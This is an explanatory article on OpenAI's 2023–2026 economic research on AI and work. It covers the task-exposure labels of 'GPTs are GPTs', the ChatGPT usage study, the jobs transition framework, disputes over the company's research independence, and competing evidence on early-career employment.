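# OpenAI's economic research on AI and labor, 2023 to 2025

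## Who does the research, and the dispute over its independence

OpenAI published three widely cited studies of AI and work between 2023 and 2025. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock estimated which tasks a language model could speed up. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard sorted users' messages by what the users wanted. For GDPval (2025), OpenAI's researchers had professionals compare the models' finished work with that of people in the same occupation. None of the three studies measures jobs lost or gained.

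### Occupations and tasks

All three studies describe an occupation as a bundle of tasks, as labor economists have done for decades. A task is one unit of work, such as preparing a tax return. An accountant prepares returns but also advises clients, tracks down missing documents and takes responsibility for mistakes. New technology usually takes over some of these tasks and leaves the rest, so researchers can give a clear answer about whether a machine can prepare a particular return, but not about whether it can do accounting.

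*Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), by OpenAI's own economists, argues that an occupation can survive the automation of many of its tasks because customers want a person, because an institution needs someone to hold accountable, or because lower prices raise demand. If cheaper tax returns bring in more clients, for example, a firm may hire; otherwise, fewer accountants can do the same work. Researchers therefore need to measure displacement, the loss of jobs or paid work because a machine does the tasks, separately from which tasks a machine can do.

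Lists of tasks usually come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that covers more than 900 occupations. For each occupation, it lists specific tasks as well as broader work activities, such as gathering or documenting information, that recur across many occupations. Most of the material comes from questionnaires completed by workers and occupational experts, who rate each task's importance and frequency. O*NET doesn't record how many hours each task takes, so a share of tasks is not the same as a share of working time.

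Much of the dispute over OpenAI's research is about whether outsiders can check it. O*NET is free to download, so anyone with a language model can redo an estimate based on it, but only OpenAI can re-examine the ChatGPT messages.

### From policy research to a chief economist

The work started with OpenAI's policy research staff. In 2022 the company called for outside researchers to study the economic impacts of its language models, and members of that staff later wrote the 2023 paper with Rock, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. By 2024 Mishkin led a small economics group inside AGI Readiness, a team run by Miles Brundage. The team studied how well prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

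On October 22, 2024, OpenAI named Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji its first chief economist (OpenAI, 2024). Chatterji, a professor of business and public policy at Duke University, had been chief economist of the US Department of Commerce and had overseen the $52 billion CHIPS and Science Act from the Biden White House. He was hired to study economic growth and job creation, the effects of building AI infrastructure, longer-term labor market trends, and ways to help workers benefit from the technology. OpenAI hoped the research would inform policymakers and help them prepare for challenges. The post also had a commercial purpose from the start, since OpenAI expected the research to help it serve its developers and help businesses grow.

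Brundage announced his resignation the day after. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the economics group would move under Chatterji and the rest of AGI Readiness would join other teams. David Meyer of Fortune suggested in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) that losing the economists may have finally prompted Brundage to leave, but Brundage did not give this as a reason.

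In July 2025 OpenAI brought in two outside economists to work with Chatterji for twelve months on a research agenda and on metrics for AI's effect on jobs and productivity (OpenAI, 2025). Jason Furman of Harvard had chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and Michael Strain came from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-of-center think tank. The pair were politically balanced, but the setting was less neutral, since OpenAI housed the project in its new Washington "Workshop", alongside product demonstrations and training for "key economic stakeholders", and announced it together with a note on how much ChatGPT had raised productivity.

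Chatterji still holds the post. He spoke at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco as OpenAI's chief economist in June 2026, and he was recruiting for his team under the same title in August, according to the German news report *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026).

### The case against self-study

The argument for distrusting OpenAI's research on itself is that the company holds the data, decides what to publish, and gains when the findings reassure people, so it is less likely to publish findings that would alarm them. Selective publication could make the record as a whole misleading even if every published number were correct.

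OpenAI has almost exclusive access to ChatGPT messages, and the team has organized itself around that advantage. In the conversation published as the San Francisco Fed's *The Economic Value of AI at Work and at Home* (2026), Chatterji said that he picks papers by asking whether they use data that only OpenAI has. He would leave labor market studies that don't need those data to bodies such as the Census Bureau. This is a sensible division of labor for a small team, but it steers the team toward the questions whose answers outsiders are least able to check.

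Employment data, by contrast, comes from payrolls and household surveys that OpenAI does not control. Chatterji told the same audience that *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, had shifted his views more than any other study. The paper found weaker hiring of early-career workers in the years since ChatGPT appeared. Chatterji disclosed that he now sits on the board of Brynjolfsson's lab. OpenAI could not have kept that result from the public, but it can withhold evidence connecting such a result to how the affected workers and their employers used ChatGPT.

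OpenAI controls what its own staff publish. Brundage wrote that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he could no longer publish on everything he cared about, and that for him "the constraints have become too much". He also called some limits on publishing reasonable in industry, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. Meyer described increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say, but Brundage's own account is milder. He cited a lack of time along with the constraints, and he gave no example of a finding that OpenAI blocked. Meyer also recalled a sharper episode, revealed in 2023, in which chief executive Sam Altman rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized the company.

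OpenAI has mixed incentives when it reports on AI and jobs. It faces possible regulation and spent 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has obvious reasons to prefer calm about jobs. But its product sells better if it can do more, and a high estimate of what models can do attracts employers even as it frightens their workers. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar reported that business use of the strongest models grew faster where the gains on GDPval were larger. That is only a correlation, but it helps OpenAI make the commercial case for more capable models.

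Together, the two incentives favor the message that the models can do a great deal of professional work and that the people who do this work now will be better off. The team's public statements lean this way. In its essay *The “How” and “Why”*, the first belief it lists about AI's abilities is that AI already does economically valuable work at least as well as trained professionals. In June 2026 Chatterji described AI as a complement to workers so far, and pointed to a US unemployment rate below 5%.

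Chatterji may well be right, even though his view suits OpenAI. However, the unemployment rate is weak support for it. He thinks there is good evidence of some effect on early-career workers, but he noted that they are too small a group to move the aggregate much.

Reassuring findings do not suit every developer either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has warned repeatedly that AI could automate much white-collar work, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of fear-mongering to capture its regulators. The political commentator Kyle Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, credited Anthropic with publishing an experiment in which junior engineers who used its coding tool worked little faster and understood their work less well. He added that Anthropic has built its brand partly on bad results. The direction of a company's bias therefore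 depends partly on its strategy.

The remaining conclusion is that unwelcome findings are less likely to appear. OpenAI does publish some uncomfortable material. The April 2026 framework on job transitions sorts 921 occupations partly by their risk of automation, and the team lists layoffs among its research subjects. In August 2026 OpenAI published a 69-page report on companies' use of ChatGPT, which showed no meaningful association between revenue per employee and how heavily a firm's employees used the product, with other factors held constant.

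This last example is weaker than it seems. Emily Forlini of Fortune drew attention to it in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* (2026). She found the result in one small table on page 35 and noted that the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT. The null result therefore concerns which firms became heavy users, not whether ChatGPT raised revenue, which nobody tested. Publishing it was good practice, but it did not require OpenAI to admit anything damaging.

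### What insiders told reporters

The weaker version of the conclusion, that OpenAI drops or softens some unwelcome work, needs evidence from inside the company. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harms of AI. The article also mentioned Brundage's departure in 2024. The only person it named as having left the economic research team was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025.

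According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), a summary of the WIRED report, Cunningham wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team felt a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other team member had left. An outside economist who had worked with OpenAI complained anonymously to WIRED that the company increasingly published work favorable to its technology. One recent favorable example was a report that users save 40 to 60 minutes a day.

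Cunningham co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* at OpenAI with Chatterji, Deming and four others, so his message carries weight as testimony about the team. According to METR's staff page, he now works on how to evaluate AI's abilities at the nonprofit, which tests AI models. He still lists the study among his working papers, so his complaint is no reason to think its numbers are wrong.

WIRED also reported that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Lehane is a veteran political operative who had earlier worked on communications and policy at Airbnb. This put the economists in the department that manages OpenAI's relations with governments, an especially bad place for them if the concern is that their research will serve as advocacy.

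The economists may since have moved out of Lehane's department. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Economist*, lists a post on the Economic Research team under Finance. OpenAI's website also filed the April 2026 jobs framework under "Global Affairs" and the December 2026 report on demand under "Research". These labels point to a move, but they don't show whom the team reports to. If the economists now work in finance, they are further from the company's lobbyists but no further from its sales story. When the August report on business customers came out, the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, promoted its findings on LinkedIn as a lesson for corporate leaders.

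OpenAI responded to WIRED's account both internally and publicly. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote to staff after Cunningham left that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects. He said OpenAI is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and that it has to take responsibility for the outcomes because it brings AI into the world. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander said publicly that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team analyzes disruptions as well as benefits.

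Neither reply fully answers the allegation. Friedlander's is about the amount of research, but a team can publish more every year and still leave out the same kind of finding. Kwon's is closer to a defense of the practice than a denial of it. The defense has some merit, because a firm could do harm by announcing that its product will ruin a profession without offering a plan. But a university economist does not have to offer a plan before publishing.

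Similar claims appeared again in spring 2026 in a New York Times article by Jasmine Sun. Saunders reports that several people told Sun anonymously that Lehane had killed or sidelined research on AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural gap, how ChatGPT steers users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. According to one unattributed quote, the company was unwilling to release anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it". Lehane replied on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Saunders reads this as a kinder description of the same practice. That reading seems fair for the forecasts, but it fits badly with the gender-gap research, because counting how many women use ChatGPT is clearly applied work.

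This testimony is fairly good evidence that several people inside OpenAI believed the company held back work for reasons other than quality. Two reporters heard this months apart, one of the people is named and put the concern in writing, and Brundage had complained on the record about publishing limits a year earlier. They could all be wrong about the company's motives, but they are unlikely to have invented the friction over publishing.

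Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the dropped projects had produced results, whether those results were bad for the company, or whether the work was any good. Every research group abandons projects, and the person whose project was abandoned is rarely the best judge of why. Saunders grants that there are fair objections to long-run forecasts about such a new technology. Judging a claim of suppression also requires knowing how many projects there were in total, and no figure is available. Five sidelined projects out of eight would mean something very different from five out of sixty. Saunders compares the situation with that of drug companies, which for decades did not publish failed clinical trials, until reforms forced disclosure. A public list of the studies OpenAI starts, with the reason for each one it stops, would do more to settle the dispute than more anonymous accounts.

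### Outside authors, released data and the Exchange

OpenAI has no such list. It does have three other safeguards, and they protect against different failures.

Outside co-authors are the oldest safeguard. Rock worked on the 2023 paper and Deming on the ChatGPT study, and both have academic reputations to lose if the analysis is shoddy. That protects against bad work in published papers, but a co-author of one paper has no say over whether others are published. Co-authors are also less independent when OpenAI pays them. The August 2026 report had five authors, two of them professors, David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton. Forlini found a footnote stating that both had contributed as paid contractors for OpenAI. Tambe is also one of three "economists in residence" whom OpenAI lists as part-time members of the team. When Brundage left OpenAI, the company offered him funding,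 computing credits and early access to models for his later work, and he hesitated because accepting might compromise "the reality and/or perception of independence".

The company also releases data. Chatterji told the San Francisco Fed that figures from the ChatGPT study are online for nearly every country and that his team updates them each quarter. Outsiders can download these and plot their own trends, but the figures are totals that OpenAI computed after a language model sorted the messages into categories. A reader who suspects that the sorting is off cannot redo it without the original messages. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold those, since they are private conversations and would not be safe to publish.

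The most ambitious safeguard is the Economic Research Exchange, which OpenAI (2026) launched on June 8, 2026, to produce "credible, independent evidence" on AI's economic effects. In a request for proposals published the same day, OpenAI (2026) offered each project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access under a non-disclosure agreement to approved usage data, but not to the conversations themselves.

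OpenAI chooses the projects. Its criteria include rigor, feasibility and relevance to the priority questions of its own economics team, several of which concern possible harms from AI. The first is how to get beyond exposure (judgments about which tasks AI could speed up) and measure which occupations are actually seeing displacement or growth. Others concern who fails to benefit from AI and whether it concentrates markets.

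The first cohort, which OpenAI announced in August, has fourteen projects. Its researchers include Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Edward Miguel of Berkeley. Economists of their standing don't need OpenAI's $25,000, and OpenAI would find it hard to silence them.

Under the terms, researchers "retain independence in study design and analysis", but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's team and take anything they want to publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The context requirement is more open-ended than a check for privacy or legal compliance, because a reviewer can always ask for more context and would be most tempted to do so with a paper on job losses. Each project must produce at least one written output, which can be an unpublished memo.

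The request for proposals does not give researchers the right to publish over OpenAI's objection, nor does it explicitly give OpenAI the right to block publication. Its terms are described as preliminary, with the binding terms to be set in a contract with each researcher. University economists who work with company data often insist on a clause that gives the company a fixed period to review the results, after which the economists may publish whatever they found. Whether the fourteen teams obtained such a clause matters more to the independence of their results than who paid for the research assistants.

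## Which tasks a language model could speed up ("GPTs are GPTs", 2023)

The oldest of the three studies, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), is the easiest for outsiders to check because it uses no data from ChatGPT. The researchers went through the tasks that O*NET lists for each US occupation. They called a task exposed if they judged that a large language model, alone or with added software, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

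A task can be exposed even if a machine can't do it alone. If a language model cuts the time needed to write a report from four hours to two, the task is exposed but not automated, because somebody still has to put in the two hours. Exposure also doesn't imply adoption or displacement. A law firm may never buy the tool, or it may buy it and take on more clients instead of cutting staff. Eloundou and colleagues left open whether the models would help workers or replace them, and did not predict when employers would start using them.

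### Labels and scores

"GPTs are GPTs" covers 19,265 tasks and 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general descriptions that several occupations can share. This sharing is a problem because a language model may help with the same activity much more in one occupation than in another. For example, a casino cashier who cashes checks at a window and an online merchant who emails order confirmations both carry out the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions", but a language model is far more useful to the merchant.

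Raters had to picture a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model, which could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year. They then chose a label:

- E0, no exposure: the model saves less than half the time or makes the result worse. Repairing a defective product is E0 because it takes hands.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone halves the time, through an interface such as ChatGPT. Translation and summaries of medium-length documents belong here.
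- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone is not enough, but the rater can easily imagine software built on it that would halve the time, such as a tool that searches a company's own records.

One worked example given to raters labels the task of prescribing allergy medication as E2, with a note that a human still has to make the final decision. Raters had a separate label for tasks that need image tools, and "GPTs are GPTs" merges that label into E2.

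Eloundou and colleagues labeled the clearly physical activities themselves. Contractors who had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labeled the other activities and a subset of the tasks. GPT-4 then labeled every task separately, using slightly different instructions.

"GPTs are GPTs" scores an occupation by adding the share of its tasks labeled E1 to the share labeled E2, with E2 given a weight of 0 (alpha), one half (beta) or 1 (zeta). Suppose a job has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1 and four are E2. Alpha is 0.2, beta is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and zeta is 0.6. With the same labels, the job is more than half exposed only under zeta.

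| Score | Formula | The ten-task job | Average occupation (human labels) | US workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Beta | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 19% |
| Zeta | E1 + E2 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 49% |

### What the authors found

The study's best-known results use beta. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half.

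Better-paid work was generally more exposed. O*NET sorts occupations into five zones by how much preparation they require. Average beta on the human labels rose from 0.06 in the lowest zone, where median income was about $30,000, to 0.47 in the fourth, which typically requires a bachelor's degree. It fell to 0.43 in the fifth, which includes lawyers and pharmacists. Interpreters and translators had the highest alpha, at 76.5%. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, had no exposed tasks on any measure.

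The 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by models with simple interfaces. Counting current and likely future software raised the share to just over 46%. These figures are revisions of the 3% (alpha) and 49% (zeta) in the 2023 version. The *Science* abstract reports these two extremes instead of the middle score, beta, which was 19% in the 2023 abstract. A reader comparing the two abstracts could easily mistake this change of measure for exposure more than doubling in a year.

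### Are GPTs general-purpose technologies?

In the title, the first "GPT" stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model behind ChatGPT, and the second stands for "general-purpose technology". Economists use the second term for a technology, such as printing or the steam engine, that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving, and leads people to invent other things that use it.

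Eloundou and colleagues relied on other people's evidence that language models improve over time. Their own data show that most occupations and nearly all industries had some exposure, but this is only potential spread. As evidence that the models could lead to further inventions, they pointed to the gap between alpha and zeta. On the human labels the gap is 0.32, more than twice alpha, which suggests that added software matters more than the model alone. But raters gave the E2 label when they could easily imagine the software, so the gap reflects what people in 2023 expected others to build and can't show that anyone would build it.

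Later evidence supports the title's claim more strongly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI appears to meet all three conditions for a general-purpose technology. They cited growing adoption, new products such as coding assistants, and rapid improvement in the models. They also found that the effects on aggregate productivity were still small, which is common in the early years of such a technology. The title was probably right, but the 2023 paper's data showed only that many kinds of work could be affected.

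### How far to trust the labels

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors who rated the activities knew the models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and mostly labeled each activity without knowing which jobs it belonged to. Someone who has never done a job can easily miss what makes it slow. The researchers also adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its labels closer to the human ones, so GPT-4 is not a fully independent check on the contractors.

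Even so, people and GPT-4 disagreed badly about which tasks the model could speed up alone. Their alpha labels matched 80.8% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.22. The match rate was high because E1 is rare. Human raters gave it to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%, so two raters assigning labels at random at those rates would still agree on about 75% of tasks, mostly ones that neither labeled E1. The published figures imply that GPT-4 chose E1 for only about a third of the tasks that people had labeled E1.

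Zeta is much more reliable. Agreement was about the same, at 82.1%, but the correlation was 0.65, because roughly half of all tasks count as exposed, which makes chance agreement much lower. The labels are reasonably good at separating tasks that a model might help with from tasks like laying stone, but poor at showing which tasks need extra software first, and alpha depends entirely on that distinction.

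Beta depends on it too, and adds an arbitrary weight. "GPTs are GPTs" sets the weight at one half to allow for the investment that added software requires, but this value was not estimated from data. With a weight of one quarter, average exposure on the human labels would be 0.22 instead of 0.30, and with three quarters it would be 0.38. The choice matters less for ranking occupations than for figures like "19% of workers", which depend on how many jobs cross a fixed threshold. The paper also describes the required 50% time saving as somewhat arbitrary, and its authors guessed that real savings would be smaller than their estimates.

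### Science and critical thinking

"GPTs are GPTs" concluded that occupations requiring science and critical thinking were less likely to be affected by the language models of the time. This 2023 finding has held up especially poorly. It came from a regression of occupations' exposure on O*NET's ratings of how important various skills are to each occupation, scaled from 0 to 1. With exposure measured by beta, the coefficients were +0.62 for programming, +0.47 for writing, −0.23 for science and −0.20 for critical thinking.

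Scientists could still be highly exposed. Each coefficient compares occupations that are alike in the other skills, and scientists also write and program a great deal. Animal scientists and survey researchers were among the five most exposed occupations on the human beta scores, and mathematicians had a zeta of 100%. Daniel Rock, a co-author, told Knowledge at Wharton that language models were much more likely to affect knowledge workers, including scientists.

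The finding is now out of date as a claim about what models can't do. Carollo and colleagues write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development. Their examples include what they call the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, and the use of AI coding tools in AI research. The raters judged a model that could read 2,000 words at a time. Relabeling the tasks for today's models would very likely raise the exposure of scientific work, though the coefficient could stay negative if exposure rose more for other work.

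### From exposure to productivity

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu of MIT used the labels to estimate how much AI would add to productivity, a question the original study had left open. He started from Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

He counted about 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, as exposed. He then assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI on 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4%, the gain over ten years is about 0.66% (0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066).

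The arithmetic is right, but the result is only as reliable as its inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which has different costs from a language model that a worker can open in a browser. If firms used AI on every exposed task, the same formula would give about 2.9%. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the broader objection that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. This objection is strong if AI speeds up research, because the formula counts only savings on existing tasks and not what new discoveries would add.

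The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's approach to the 2024 classification of tasks. Its economists call a job exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and they estimate that 42% of current jobs are exposed. This is close to the 46% in *Science* partly by coincidence, because automating an activity is a stricter test than halving the time it takes.

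### From exposure to jobs

Other researchers use exposure to sort occupations into groups, then use payroll and survey data to see how employment changed in each group.

The most influential example, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses GPT-4's beta scores. It analyzed records from the payroll company ADP and found a 16% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. An August 2026 update (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) put the gap at 19%. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest, which makes the ratio between them 19% lower (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The 16% and 19% figures are not directly comparable, because the first adjusts for shocks to individual firms. On the update's simpler measure, the gap widened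 from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and the authors see no widespread job loss across the economy. They don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence between occupations also began before ChatGPT.

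The dispute centers on that last problem. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used the same source for exposure but looked at unemployment insurance claims. They found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off afterward. The risk also followed interest rates. Once they accounted for higher rates affecting exposed occupations more, exposure after ChatGPT's launch explained almost no additional unemployment risk.

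Young people who have never held a job generally can't claim unemployment insurance, so these records miss many of the workers in question. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward were entering exposed jobs at lower rates, again starting before ChatGPT. But their data on job starts end in December 2024, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. Interest rates can explain much of the early decline, but they explain the later widening less well.

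Research on other data has not settled the matter. In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no visible relation between measures of exposure and changes in employment or unemployment, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). Its June 2026 update again found no connection between AI use and either one, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

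By November, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland had reported a contrary result. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find new jobs. This fits the payroll evidence on hiring, but it is open to Frank and colleagues' objection that a comparison starting in late 2022 can pick up the effects of higher interest rates.

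The findings on recent graduates differ but may be compatible. In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, new graduates from the most exposed majors had initial declines of 5 percentage points in employment and 13% in earnings, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. They looked at graduates of all majors together, which could hide a decline in a few. Unemployment figures also don't count graduates who take lower-paying jobs, such as a computer science graduate who works in a shop.

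Carollo and colleagues judge that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and that most of the transition is probably still ahead. I think this is a fair reading of the evidence so far. Measures of exposure have helped find a group of workers in trouble, but they can't show the cause.

### The AI Jobs Transition Framework

By April 2026, OpenAI's own economists were calling exposure "too blunt a measure" to predict which jobs will face disruption soon (Richmond, 2026, *The AI jobs transition framework*). For example, court reporters rank near the top on some exposure scores, but most jurisdictions still require a person to certify the transcript.

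Richmond keeps the 2023 labels and counts a task as exposed whether or not it needs added software, as the zeta measure does. The framework adds two measures. "Human necessity" covers jobs that need a person for legal accountability, a personal relationship, as in teaching, or physical work. Demand elasticity is how much more of a service customers would buy if it became cheaper. An elasticity of −1.5 means a 10% price cut raises the quantity sold by 15%.

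Richmond uses these measures to sort occupations into four groups. Jobs where AI can't yet do much of the work make up 46% of US employment and see less immediate change. Another 12% of employment is in jobs that could grow because lower costs would bring in enough new demand. A further 24% is in jobs where demand would not grow enough, and these would reorganize around the parts that still need a person, possibly with fewer workers. The remaining 18% is in jobs that have neither protection and face a relatively high risk of automation in the near term. Richmond stresses that these are not forecasts of job losses.

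This is a better way to think about jobs than exposure alone, but the demand elasticities are less reliable than the exposure estimates. Richmond got them by asking an OpenAI model how demand for each occupation's output would respond to a price cut, and describes them as rough proxies. An occupation's outlook can depend heavily on these elasticities. For example, Richmond lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should help them grow, but OpenAI's summary of the framework gives them as a plausible example of jobs that will reorganize.

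Unemployment has not yet risen more in the high-risk jobs than in the other groups either. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in the high-risk jobs, in the jobs Richmond expects to be reorganized, and in those that could grow. It rose by 0.6 points, from 4.5% to 5.1%, in the jobs with less immediate change. However, Richmond groups unemployed people by their most recent occupation, so the comparison leaves out graduates who have never found a job.

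## What people use ChatGPT for (2025)

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examines what people actually ask a language model to do, whereas exposure scores are judgments about what one could speed up. The study sorts a random sample of messages by purpose, topic and work activity, and reports each category's message share, which is the percentage of messages in that category. Message shares do not measure shares of working time or of jobs.

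### How the researchers sampled and sorted messages

The main sample came from the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro) between May 2024 and June 2025. It left out Business, Enterprise and Education accounts (Orland, 2025, *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*). According to Sherwood News, it covered only logged-in adults who had not opted out of sharing their messages for training. People who handle confidential documents have good reason to opt out, so the sample probably misses some professional work even on the consumer plans.

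Orland puts the sample at 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 1.5 million without explaining the difference. The smaller figure matches other descriptions of the main sample, so it is the one to use for the message shares. The larger figure may include messages drawn for other parts of the study. With a million messages, the random error on a share of 27% is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the difference hardly affects the results, and errors in sorting messages into categories are a much bigger risk.

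OpenAI later explained that the researchers drew conversations at random and then picked one message from each. A conversation with forty messages therefore had the same chance of selection as a conversation with one. If work conversations tend to be longer than personal ones, this method understates work's share of all messages.

GPT-5 classified the messages, using up to ten earlier messages in the conversation as context, and no researcher read them. OpenAI's published instructions told the model to decide whether the latest message seemed "likely to be related to doing some work/employment". They give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The model had no information about the user's job, so a dermatologist's question about ice and pimples for a patient would probably count as non-work. The model also had to choose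 one of the two labels, whereas the classifier in *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, could answer "unclear".

To check the model's labels, the researchers compared them with human labels for 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* criticized this sample as tiny and pointed out that the human labelers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.46 on topic and only 0.13 on interaction quality.

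This seriously weakens the finer results, because if people can't agree on a message's topic, there is no firm standard for testing the model. The sample is also too small to check rare categories. Programming makes up 4.2% of messages in the study, so only about six of the 149 conversations would concern it. The broad pattern is probably right, but a gap of one or two percentage points between topics means little.

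The researchers wanted to link usage to occupations without seeing any individual's job next to that person's messages. An outside vendor held the employment data, and the researchers could run only approved queries that returned totals, according to Harvard's summary. The system withheld results for groups of fewer than 100 users, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. This protects users well but excludes small occupations from the results.

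### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

By July 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, about 10% of the world's adults. They sent 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. UNU reports that users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of messages. Adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

Among ChatGPT users whose first names are typically masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI. These are shares of users, so they don't show whether women use ChatGPT as often as men or for the same purposes.

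Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages into 24 topics and combined these into broader groups. Three groups account for nearly 80% of messages:

- Practical guidance (28.3%) is advice fitted to the user, such as a study plan or a workout routine. Tutoring and teaching alone make up 10.2% of all messages.
- Writing (28.1%) includes drafting, editing, summarizing and translation. More than half of these messages ask ChatGPT to edit or translate text that the user supplies.
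- Seeking information (21.3%) is the closest substitute for a web search.

Writing is the most common use of ChatGPT at work, making up about 40% of work messages. Technical help, which includes programming, makes up about 10%. Relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of all messages.

The low figure for programming covers only ChatGPT's consumer plans, not AI use in general. In Anthropic's early-2025 data on its chatbot, Claude, more than a third of conversations matched the tasks of computer and mathematical occupations. Anthropic counted only conversations it could match to a job task, which raises the share, but programmers also seem to favor Claude and specialized coding tools.

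A separate classification sorts messages by what the user wants. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, as in "What was the inflation rate last year?" "Doing" means requesting finished output, such as an email or a piece of code. "Expressing" covers small talk and statements of feeling. Over the whole sample, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing.

### Why the work share fell while work use grew

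The study's most quoted finding is that more than 70% of messages have nothing to do with work. The daily counts, which eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025) reproduces from the paper, show that people were not giving up on ChatGPT at work, although the percentage is easy to read that way.

| Messages per day (millions) | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 | 716 | 3.4 times |
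| Non-work | 238 | 1,911 | 8.0 times |
| Total | 451 | 2,627 | 5.8 times |
| Work share | 47% | 27% | |

Work messages more than tripled in a year, but their share of all messages fell because non-work messages grew eightfold. The number of work messages is more relevant to the labor market than their share, since an employer's need for staff doesn't depend on how many people also use ChatGPT outside work.

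More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes within groups of users who had signed up at the same time. Existing users were sending more of these messages, so new users explain only part of the growth.

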